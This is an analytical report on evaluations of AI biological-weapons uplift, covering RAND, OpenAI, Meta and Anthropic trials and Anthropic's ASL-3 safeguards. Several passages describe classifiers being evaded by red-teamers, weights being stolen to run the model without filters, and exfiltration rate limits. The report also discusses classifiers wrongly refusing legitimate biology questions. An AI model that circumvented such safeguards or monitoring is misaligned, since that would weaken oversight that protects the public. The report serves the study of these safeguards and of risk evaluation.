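
Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point on the 9-point scale. This follows from their published figures. The difference of 0.22 points was 0.49 standard errors, so one standard error (the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate) was about 0.45 points. With so few teams, a difference has to be about 2.2 standard errors, or about 1.0 point, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

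But if the chatbots had really improved plans by 1.0 point, random variation would still have pushed the measured difference below 1.0 about half the time, so the study had only about a 50% chance of finding a significant effect. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance, which would have required a real benefit of about 1.4 points. For a real benefit of half a point, the chance was about one in six.

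RAND reported a p-value of 0.64. This means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.22 points, in either direction, about 64% of the time. It does not mean there is a 64% chance that chatbots make no difference. The 95% confidence interval calculated from RAND's figures is about −1.2 to +0.8 points. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with chatbots lowering the average score by more than a point, having no effect, or raising it from 3.5 to about 4.3.

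A larger study would have narrowed this range, but slowly, because chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of teams. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22. Their standard error suggests they would need about 16 times as many, or nearly 200 teams, and roughly twice that for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each team would need three people for up to seven weeks.

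The study is decent evidence against a very large effect of the chatbots it tested, especially as none of the plans was any good, but it is weak evidence against a moderate effect. RAND nevertheless presented as a key finding that planning a biological attack was beyond what these chatbots could help with. According to Walsh (2024), who wrote about both January studies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, RAND went further in its press release and stated that large language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor. The report itself concluded more carefully that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

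### OpenAI's trial and the argument over significance

OpenAI ran its trial with Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's company. The experts had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. Each person worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. The tasks concerned unrelated agents so nobody would learn a complete process. Participants had five hours but typically finished in about three. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

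People with GPT-4 gave more complete answers as well as more accurate ones. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 higher for students. OpenAI warned that this might partly reflect chatbots' long answers, since people searching the internet don't always write down every detail they find. GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier.

The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version, and some spent considerable time dealing with its refusals. The experts' larger gain could therefore have come from their knowledge, the unrestricted model, or both.

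The dispute was about how strict the test of significance should have been. At a 5% significance level, a test has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect, and each additional test makes at least one false alarm more likely. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures, in five tasks, for two kinds of participants, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which reduces this chance by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. Dividing by 50 would lower the level from 5% to 0.1%.

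The correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, a test for improvement at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person). At the 0.1% level, the gain has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

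OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and not made the correction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have done the test that way. He said the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, while OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to a chatbot makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably by accident.

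Marcus was right that one test of total accuracy fits the question better than 50 separate tests. But the tests OpenAI describes were one-sided, designed to detect only improvement. A one-sided test gives half the p-value of a two-sided test when the result goes in the expected direction, so the difference might not have been significant in a two-sided test like RAND's. An uncorrected test is also most convincing when researchers commit to it before they see the data. Marcus himself asked for a larger repeat with a single test registered in advance.

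Two of his other arguments were weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts in the GPT-4 group than in the other group reached a high score, and compared this to tossing five coins and getting all tails, a one-in-32 chance. But the same experts did all five tasks, so if a few stronger experts had ended up in the GPT-4 group by luck, they could have raised its results on every task. He also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. If those five would have done so in either group, a random split would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

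OpenAI summarised its finding as "at most a mild uplift", which also goes beyond the data, because an estimate of 0.88 points with a wide margin of error is compatible with a larger gain. OpenAI's discussion of the results was closer to Marcus's view than this summary was. It said that unrestricted GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats, and that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. The results suggest that the experts probably did somewhat better with GPT-4, though the trial cannot show whether the improvement would matter in practice.

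The average score may not reflect substantial help with later steps, because a participant who missed a preliminary step got no credit for more advanced steps in that part of the task, even if the answers were right. Walsh pointed out that such a person could score about the same as someone who had found nothing useful. The rule is still realistic, since a project can fail at an early step.

Trials like this tend to stay small partly because each participant learns something about biological threats. OpenAI wanted to expose as few people as possible to that information. The same concern makes it harder to run a larger study that could settle the argument.

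### Meta's test of Llama 3

In Meta's trial, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The teams with Llama 3 could also use it to search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. GPT-4 had none of these tools in OpenAI's trial, so in this respect Meta's trial was a tougher test of what its model could add.

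Experts graded the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant gain overall, for either of the two model versions it tested, or for biological and chemical scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a "low risk" of making such attacks more likely.

It is hard to judge how strongly the trial supports this conclusion. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions an analysis that found the sample large enough, but it does not give the number of teams, the size of the difference or a confidence interval. It does give the number of participants, 62, for a similar trial on cyberattacks. Without these figures, readers cannot repeat the calculation that RAND's figures allow, or tell whether Meta ruled out a gain as small as half a point or only a gain of three points. The breakdowns by model and type of weapon add little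 reassurance, because each subgroup has fewer teams and so less statistical power.

The description of the trial does not mention removing Llama 3's safeguards either. This matters more for Meta than for a company that keeps its weights private, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse. A trial with the safeguards on could miss help that the model would give without them.

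### The National Academies on biological design tools

All three trials tested chatbots. In March 2025, the National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the study that the 2023 executive order had called for. This expert consensus report concentrated on biological design tools.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that AI tools for biology could speed up discovery and design when scientists combined them with laboratory experiments. But it also found that the models available at the time had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. Fast progress is uncertain partly because these models learn from experimental data. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment. Comparable data may not exist for the properties that would make a pathogen more dangerous.

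In their news release (Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*), the Academies still called for monitoring and measures against misuse. Their report favoured an "if-then" approach, which *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes as an alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Under this approach, governments decide in advance how they would respond to particular new capabilities, and then watch for those capabilities. Companies use their capability thresholds in much the same way.

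This report and the chatbot trials are about different kinds of AI system, and findings about one kind do not apply to the other, even though both can sound like evidence that "AI adds little".

### Did the alarm outrun the evidence?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made the most detailed sceptical case. It reviewed the published studies and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern about existing models, though it described biological harm from AI as a future risk rather than an immediate threat. Academics wrote it with employees of Cohere and Mistral AI, two AI developers with a commercial interest in how governments regulated models. Critics of RAND had raised similar questions about its funding, but in both cases the arguments should be judged on their merits.

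Peppin and colleagues mainly argued in their review that finding information is only an early part of making a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release the agent. The published trials measured how well people could plan or look things up, and the reviewers knew of no study that connected AI help with those tasks to success at the later stages. So even a clear improvement in written plans would not have shown that attacks had become much more likely. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps and policymakers to focus on models built for biology more than on all general-purpose models.

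History gives this argument some support. RAND counted 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about one in 5,800, used biological weapons. Most of the biological attacks killed nobody. OpenAI found that dangerous instructions were easier to find online than it had expected, and concluded that something other than a lack of information was probably holding attackers back. But past attacks show only what attackers managed without capable AI, and even rare successes would matter a great deal if one caused a pandemic.

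Peppin and colleagues also cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed to make a biological weapon. A sceptic might take this figure as evidence that few people can do the work. But one of their sources for it was Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the MIT classroom exercise, and he was using such numbers to warn that there were already alarmingly many people who might each start a pandemic.

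The review sometimes mistakes the lack of a significant result for evidence that chatbots add nothing meaningful. Its table of studies lists every comparison with the internet as finding a "non-significant increase in risk". But RAND found a small decrease, and Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without publishing enough detail to show whether the result was significant. The studies were also not fully independent, because Gryphon Scientific took part in most of them, as the review points out. Gryphon helped to run OpenAI's trial, and two of RAND's eight graders were affiliated with it. If Gryphon's tasks or grading made AI look more or less useful than it was, several studies could share the error.

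Critics of the reassuring view replied that the studies had tested early models. Marcus argued that even if GPT-4 could not help a malicious expert overcome the last obstacle, nothing in the trial showed that its successor couldn't. RAND agreed that it had not measured how far attack planning was beyond the abilities of the chatbots it tested, so it could not predict how long its finding would hold. The sceptics mostly accepted this, since their own conclusion was limited to existing models. The two sides disagreed about how much governments and companies should do before stronger evidence arrived.

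The other reply was that the trials had stopped at planning. Walsh argued that both January studies overstated their conclusions, because RAND had tested only whether people could write a plan and OpenAI only whether they could find information. The sceptics also noted this limit but saw it as a reason for less concern, since better plans may not lead to more weapons if laboratory work is the real obstacle. But in that case, the trials measured AI's help where people need it least. An AI system no better than a search engine at planning might still be valuable to someone whose experiment had just failed.

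The small effects in the planning trials left open the most important question, which is whether AI can teach part of the practical skill that laboratory work requires. People who think it cannot will find the results reassuring, but the results are nearly irrelevant to anyone who thinks it can. Only trials with physical laboratory work could answer the question, and large ones with novices did not appear until 2026.

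### Decisions that followed the small effects

In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology wrote, in a passage quoted by Peppin and colleagues, that large language models did not "at this time" significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. Neither RAND's nor OpenAI's data could support a claim that strong, although the claim did not cover later models.

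Meta's release of Llama 3 is the decision most clearly linked to a small measured effect. Meta cited the trial when it judged the risk of release to be low. But it had already made earlier Llama models openly available, so the trial at most removed a possible reason to stop. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether a worse result would have changed the decision, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not specify how large a gain Meta would have considered too large.

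Meta effectively followed the "shown to be dangerous" rule, which is riskier for open weights than for a chatbot on a company's own servers. If a later trial had found that GPT-4 was dangerous, OpenAI could have changed its safeguards or withdrawn it, but Meta could not recall copies of Llama 3 that people had already downloaded. A developer has more reason to run a statistically powerful trial, and to publish how large an effect it could have missed, before a release that cannot be undone.

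In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report on whether the government should restrict open-weight models. One of the two public-safety risks NTIA considered was that such models would make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier for non-experts to obtain. NTIA compared the risks with those of other AI models and existing technology, and concluded that the government should not restrict the weights, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks instead, according to its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024).

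Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as writing that measuring the additional risks and benefits was "extremely difficult", and that it therefore preferred to build up the evidence. Its decision did not rest on proof that open models were safe. Small or uncertain effects made restrictions harder to justify, and the benefits of open models for small companies and researchers gave the agency a reason not to impose them as a precaution. A clear finding of large uplift might have led to a different recommendation, but no such finding was public.

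OpenAI's January trial had less influence on any release, because GPT-4 was already on the market. OpenAI described the trial as an early version of a tripwire that could signal the need for caution with later models. The company had not yet decided how large a gain should trigger it, and said more research was needed.

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had found that its more capable o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, according to Peppin and colleagues. It still rated the risk from the early versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, as limited, because they gave experts no new knowledge and could not replace the laboratory skills that non-experts lacked. This rating and the sceptics' argument both relied on the assumption that models could not make up for a lack of practical skill, which no large trial had yet tested.

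The White House went ahead with a DNA screening policy in 2024 even though the published trials had found little uplift from AI. This is further evidence that the case for screening did not depend on a large estimate of AI's help.

Developers continued to use findings of little or no uplift after 2024, sometimes measured against a different baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rated a new model's biological risk as limited partly because a trial had found no gain over a comparable open-weight model. This comparison is a sensible way to estimate what one more release adds, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk. If every new model is only slightly more helpful than the best open one, each developer can truthfully report a small effect while the help available to everyone keeps growing.

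Test scores did keep rising. Amazon reported in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 0.49 on a test about laboratory protocols, compared with 0.34 for the older Nova 1.0 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level of its safety framework.

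## Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had released all its earlier models under the weaker ASL-2, and it said it did not know whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. In Anthropic's latest trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 to write plans for a biological attack had scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. The trials published in 2024 had reported no significant gain from AI. However, Anthropic's trial was small, and the company had run it itself.

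### The rule Anthropic had set for itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. The capability threshold at issue in May 2025 was CBRN-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines this threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic background in science or technology, such as an undergraduate degree, in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

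In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it must apply the stricter standard when a model reaches the threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The policy therefore follows the "cannot be ruled out" rule. It also lets Anthropic choose a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, as long as it rules out the need for ASL-4, the next standard up. For these weapons, ASL-4 concerns substantial help to state programmes.

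Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 defines "significant" help relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline keeps gradual increases in help from going unnoticed, but it also counts help that people could already get from other companies' models by 2025. It is therefore better for judging how dangerous Claude is than for judging how much Claude's release added to the danger.

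Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. Any dangerous model should do well on a rule-out test, so a poor score shows that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test has a higher bar and is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but it is harder to run because it usually needs human participants. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests for both new models, so the most likely results were "below the threshold" and "unclear", with little chance of establishing that a model was above it.

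Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote a report, which a separate internal team criticised. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then made the decision. Outside experts gave advice, but nobody outside the company had a vote.

### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had faced the same question earlier in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ran two trials, one with its own employees and one with outside contractors, in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write plans. Anthropic reported that the contractors averaged 24% without a model and 50% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both trials, plans written with the model scored about 2.1 times as high on average. One employee scored 91%, but every plan contained at least one critical mistake that would have made it fail in practice.

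Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to stay under ASL-2. This was an overall judgement, and some of the tests were inconclusive. On a long virology task, for example, the model scored 69.7%. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out the need for ASL-3 and a score above 80% would be evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

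After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it. Anthropic says it wanted the protections working before they became compulsory and expected to need practice to get them right. So the trend up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet first led Anthropic to prepare the safeguards, and the results for Claude Opus 4 gave it grounds to activate them.

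### The plan-writing trial

The table lists the tests that Anthropic used to decide whether the new models needed ASL-3.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-writing trial, score compared with the control group | Acceptable at 2.8 times or less, significant additional risk at 5 times or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed mark | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially increased risk in some parts of the process |
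| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Close to human level on three | Human level or better on three |

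In the trial, groups of eight to ten people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside companies, and biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4.

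Anthropic had set its thresholds of 2.8 and 5 times before this trial, based on its analysis of how attacks might happen. It intended them for a more realistic trial but also used them for a paper exercise. Anthropic considered this cautious because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out.

Claude Opus 4's result of 2.53 times was therefore in the acceptable range, below the lower mark of 2.8 times, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. This was reasonable given how small the trial was. With a control score of 25%, the Claude Opus 4 group needed an average of 70% to reach 2.8 times, only seven points more than it got. The ratio would also have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5%, and replacing one or two participants could have lowered its average that much.

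Anthropic gives a range of plus or minus 13 points for both averages but does not explain what the range means. If it is the standard deviation between participants and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to about 4. If it is a margin of error for each average, the interval is wider. Either way, the data are compatible with a result well within the acceptable range and with one well above it. Unlike the results of RAND's trial, they are hard to reconcile with no effect at all.

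The ratio also depends on the grading. Deloitte updated its rubric between the two rounds of testing, and the measured uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 times to 1.53 times. If the old rubric had raised the figure for Claude Opus 4 in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5 times, above the lower mark. Anthropic has not published either rubric, so nobody outside the project can tell which was better.

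The trial can also be scored by the average of the group that used the model. Before testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had registered an average of 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. An average below 50% would suggest that the plans got several key steps wrong. The group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, between the two.

All the participants' plans, including those written with Claude Opus 4, contained critical failures, so the 2.53 figure does not mean that Claude makes a person two and a half times as likely to carry out an attack.

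### Red-teaming and the virology tasks

Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models for three days. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Several of Anthropic's outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. It still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. These findings are expert opinions and, like most red-teaming, had no comparison group.

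In the long virology tasks, Claude Opus 4 worked alone with software tools through a realistic series of steps. Its 83% on one task, above the 80% mark for crossing the threshold, was the strongest single result in favour of activation. However, this was its best score in five attempts, and a novice might not know which of the five answers to trust. On another biology test, Anthropic itself preferred the average score because an attacker couldn't check which answers were right. Most of the improvement in the virology tasks came from design work done on a computer, with less from the laboratory protocols, which are closer to the practical skill that novices lack.

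Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of the 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This result gave little reason for concern, although Anthropic considers the test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand. Every recent Claude model had already scored above the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, so that test could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

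The results for Claude Opus 4 therefore conflicted. The model passed the mark for danger on one virology task, fell between the two marks on the other, was slightly on the acceptable side in the plan-writing trial and was well short of the mark on the weapons questions. These results did not prove that the model was dangerous, but they left Anthropic without the confidence it needed, that the model was well below the threshold, to release it with existing safeguards.

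Anthropic's rule was harder to apply to Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day. The model scored above 50% on both virology tasks, which put it in the range where Anthropic says a model needs further evaluation. The plan-writing trial had also used an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision, and it released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Deloitte had found the model similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared.

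Comparing a new model with one already judged acceptable is sensible if the difference between them is small, but a company that does this repeatedly could miss a gradual rise in risk. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing its creative biology test.

Anthropic applied the same policy to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, and gave the stronger safeguards to Opus 4, which had scored higher. But it had already decided to protect its most advanced model, which was Opus 4 regardless of its scores. The results therefore most clearly explain why Anthropic did not extend ASL-3 to Sonnet 4.

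### What Anthropic switched on

ASL-3 covers how people use the model and how Anthropic protects it from theft. The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's answers as they appear and can block an answer. To train the classifiers, Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited, legitimate but close to a dangerous topic, and clearly harmless, then generated artificial examples of each.

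At first, the classifiers covered only a narrow part of the subject of biological weapons. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that a novice would need to ask an AI system dozens of questions over weeks or months. The classifiers therefore target long chains of detailed help rather than single facts that anyone can look up. In Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" uses, such as those that could start a pandemic.

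Slower, more accurate monitoring systems review conversations afterwards. They can't stop an answer, but they help Anthropic find misuse and learn how often the classifiers make mistakes. The company also pays outsiders who report serious weaknesses and hires specialists to watch for any that are shared online. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), testers found a small number of ways around the classifiers, generally with considerable effort, and Anthropic had fixes for all of them.

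Automated tests gave some evidence that the classifiers worked. With the classifiers off, Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of plainly harmful requests across all subjects. This was slightly lower than the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because Opus 4 was better at biology. When Anthropic repeated the biology requests with the classifiers on, the classifiers blocked every harmful answer. But these requests were simple, and a determined attacker would ask in less obvious ways.

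Some scientists have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens. Anthropic offers exemptions from some of the blocking to organisations it has vetted by hand. It checks that each organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules, and it continues to monitor exempt users. The exemptions are for organisations that already have a relationship with the company, so they may be less useful to students and independent researchers.

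The protections against theft matter because someone who stole the model's weights could run it without any classifiers. Anthropic lists more than 100 security controls. Under one, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Another blocks unapproved software on company devices.

A less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In a hypothetical case, a thief copying one terabyte of weights at 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take almost four months, giving the security team far more time to notice it. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected to tighten them.

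### The costs

Anthropic says that running extra models on every conversation takes a "moderate" amount of additional computing power. It gives no figure, so outsiders cannot work out what the safeguards cost per user or whether a smaller company could afford them. Anthropic also expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security under ASL-3, and put its own share at 5.2%.

The classifiers also block some legitimate questions. Anthropic says such mistakes are inevitable but should affect only a narrow range of conversations, and that it reduced them significantly between the research version and the released one. It doesn't give a rate, but even a very low one could affect far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose one conversation in a million came from someone planning an attack, and the classifiers wrongly blocked one harmless conversation in 10,000. Even if they caught every dangerous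 conversation, they would block about 100 harmless ones for each. Most of the people wrongly blocked would probably be biologists, because their questions look most like the ones the classifiers are trained to block.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep computing costs and mistaken refusals low. The classifiers it released were smaller than the ones in its large public test and tuned to make fewer mistaken refusals, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might therefore offer less protection. Without figures for computing costs and mistaken refusals, nobody outside the company can judge whether it struck the right balance. The missing figures are important because the precautionary case for ASL-3 is strongest if both are low.

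### Do the tests measure the real risk?

Three weeks after the launch, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), examined eight AI developers' biorisk tests. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic had been largely justified in activating ASL-3.

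These conclusions are compatible because a model that does badly on a question test probably can't help a novice much, while one that does well may or may not be able to. By then, models had outscored human experts on most of the public tests, so the results no longer provided much reassurance, but they didn't show that the danger was real either.

Ho and Berg also criticised how little developers publish about their other tests, citing Anthropic's plan-writing trial as an example. Anthropic's mark for significant additional risk was a score five times the control group's. The control group scored 25%, so reaching that mark would have required a score of 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%.

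Anthropic gave an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not explain it. If it means an average score of 80% in the group with the model, as in the marks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 3.2 would be enough. If it means a rise of 80 percentage points, that group would have to score 105%. This ambiguity did not affect the decision on Claude Opus 4, which depended on the lower mark, but it makes it harder to say what result would have convinced Anthropic that a model had crossed the threshold.

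Anthropic withholds some marks and results from the public because a detailed rubric for a biological weapons plan could help someone write one. It says it shares its complete assessment with outside partners who test its models. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy was necessary, but pointed out that this did not explain missing details such as the range of possible scores. They concluded that readers had to take most of the results on trust, and that developers had an incentive to test too little or understate the danger.

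That incentive makes a developer's finding of low risk more suspect than a finding that costs it money. Activating ASL-3 required more computing and security work, and it annoyed some customers. But Anthropic may also have benefited from being seen as careful, so its warning is open to question too.

Sceptics often object that written tests do not measure hands-on skill, and that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, which is hard to set up without attracting attention. Ho and Berg thought both objections had some force, but noted that virologists do not seem to treat hands-on skill as more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They also warned that laboratory trials could mislead in either direction. Volunteers get a working laboratory, which an attacker might lack, but have less time and motivation than a real attacker.

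Anthropic did not claim to have answered these objections. It wrote in the system card that it was unsure how important hands-on skill was compared with theoretical knowledge, and that it relied on a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from test results. It has not published that model. In September 2025, Anthropic defended the plan-writing trials as evidence that AI could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet could, and said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study.

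Under Anthropic's rule, uncertainty is a reason for safeguards, so the weakness of the tests is not a good argument against the activation. It is a better argument against Anthropic's confidence about Claude Sonnet 4, because it is hard to see how tests that can't show one model is dangerous could show that a slightly weaker one is safe.

Anthropic tested its models for biological risks more extensively than most of its competitors did. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven AI developers, credits only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. The comparison apparently covers only newer models, since OpenAI and Meta had run trials with earlier ones. Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4 but could not tell how it would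 have done in Anthropic's trial. Other developers raised their safeguards later in 2025.

### The change to the security standard

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version still required ASL-3 safeguards to protect model weights from theft by "basic" insiders, but no longer from theft by "sophisticated" ones. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has continuous access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

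Critics accused Anthropic of weakening its standard just before it had to meet it. They pointed out that the new definition could cover a large share of the technical staff, since Anthropic had not said how many people had such access. They also argued that the change could weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them the employee's access.

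Anthropic replied that the change was minor and that stolen weights were not a major part of the risk from amateurs. The second point has some merit, because the CBRN-3 threshold concerns people with little training, and few of them could recruit an engineer at an AI company. But someone else could steal the weights for another reason and put them online, where a novice could use them without any classifiers. So the argument holds only if thieves are likely to keep the weights to themselves.

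Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 security as soon as the company finds that it can't rule out that a model has reached the capability threshold. If Anthropic reached that conclusion about Claude Opus 4 before the new standard took effect on 14 May, and its security met only the new standard, it would have broken its own policy for a time. There is no public evidence that this happened, and Anthropic could have met the old standard with temporary measures, as the critics acknowledged. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was still improving protection against more sophisticated insiders, which suggests that the new wording excluded a real weakness.

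Critics also pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it, before reaching ASL-3. Anthropic replied that it had replaced that version of the policy in October 2024, and that the current version defined the capability thresholds for the next level. This was true, but the current version lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised.

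As Perrigo noted, Anthropic itself judges whether it is complying with the policy, and breaking it carries no penalty except possible damage to its reputation. The company can also rewrite the policy with its board's approval. Anthropic's activation of the safeguards shows that it was willing to accept real burdens on the basis of an uncertain estimate, though the change of 14 May shows that it could also adjust those burdens.

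### A provisional decision

Anthropic called the activation "precautionary" and "provisional", and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further testing showed Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Some of its public statements sounded more alarming than its technical documents. Kaplan told Perrigo that someone could try to make something like Covid or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this "might be possible", but he also said Anthropic was not claiming to know the model was risky. Anthropic wrote in its report on the safeguards that the possibility of AI helping people make biological weapons was "uncertain and not yet empirically established", and that nobody could quantify the risk using solid real-world statistics.

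By September 2025, almost four months after the launch, Anthropic had not announced whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold or was safely below it. It still described ASL-3 as a precaution for models whose danger it could not rule out, and applied it only to the Claude Opus 4 family. In 2026 it introduced new thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2.

Anthropic had little reason to spend more effort on finding out whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards. If a larger trial had clearly shown that it had, Anthropic would have needed the same safeguards it was already using. A different result might have allowed Anthropic to drop them from the model, but it had already built them and expected later models to be more capable.

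## Other developers raise their safeguards, June to December 2025

On 18 June 2025, four weeks after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. High is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defined a High model as one that could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risk.

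OpenAI published no new test results with the notice. It said its o3 model was still below High, although o3 already had early versions of the new safeguards. It acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but it did not think it acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

### ChatGPT agent

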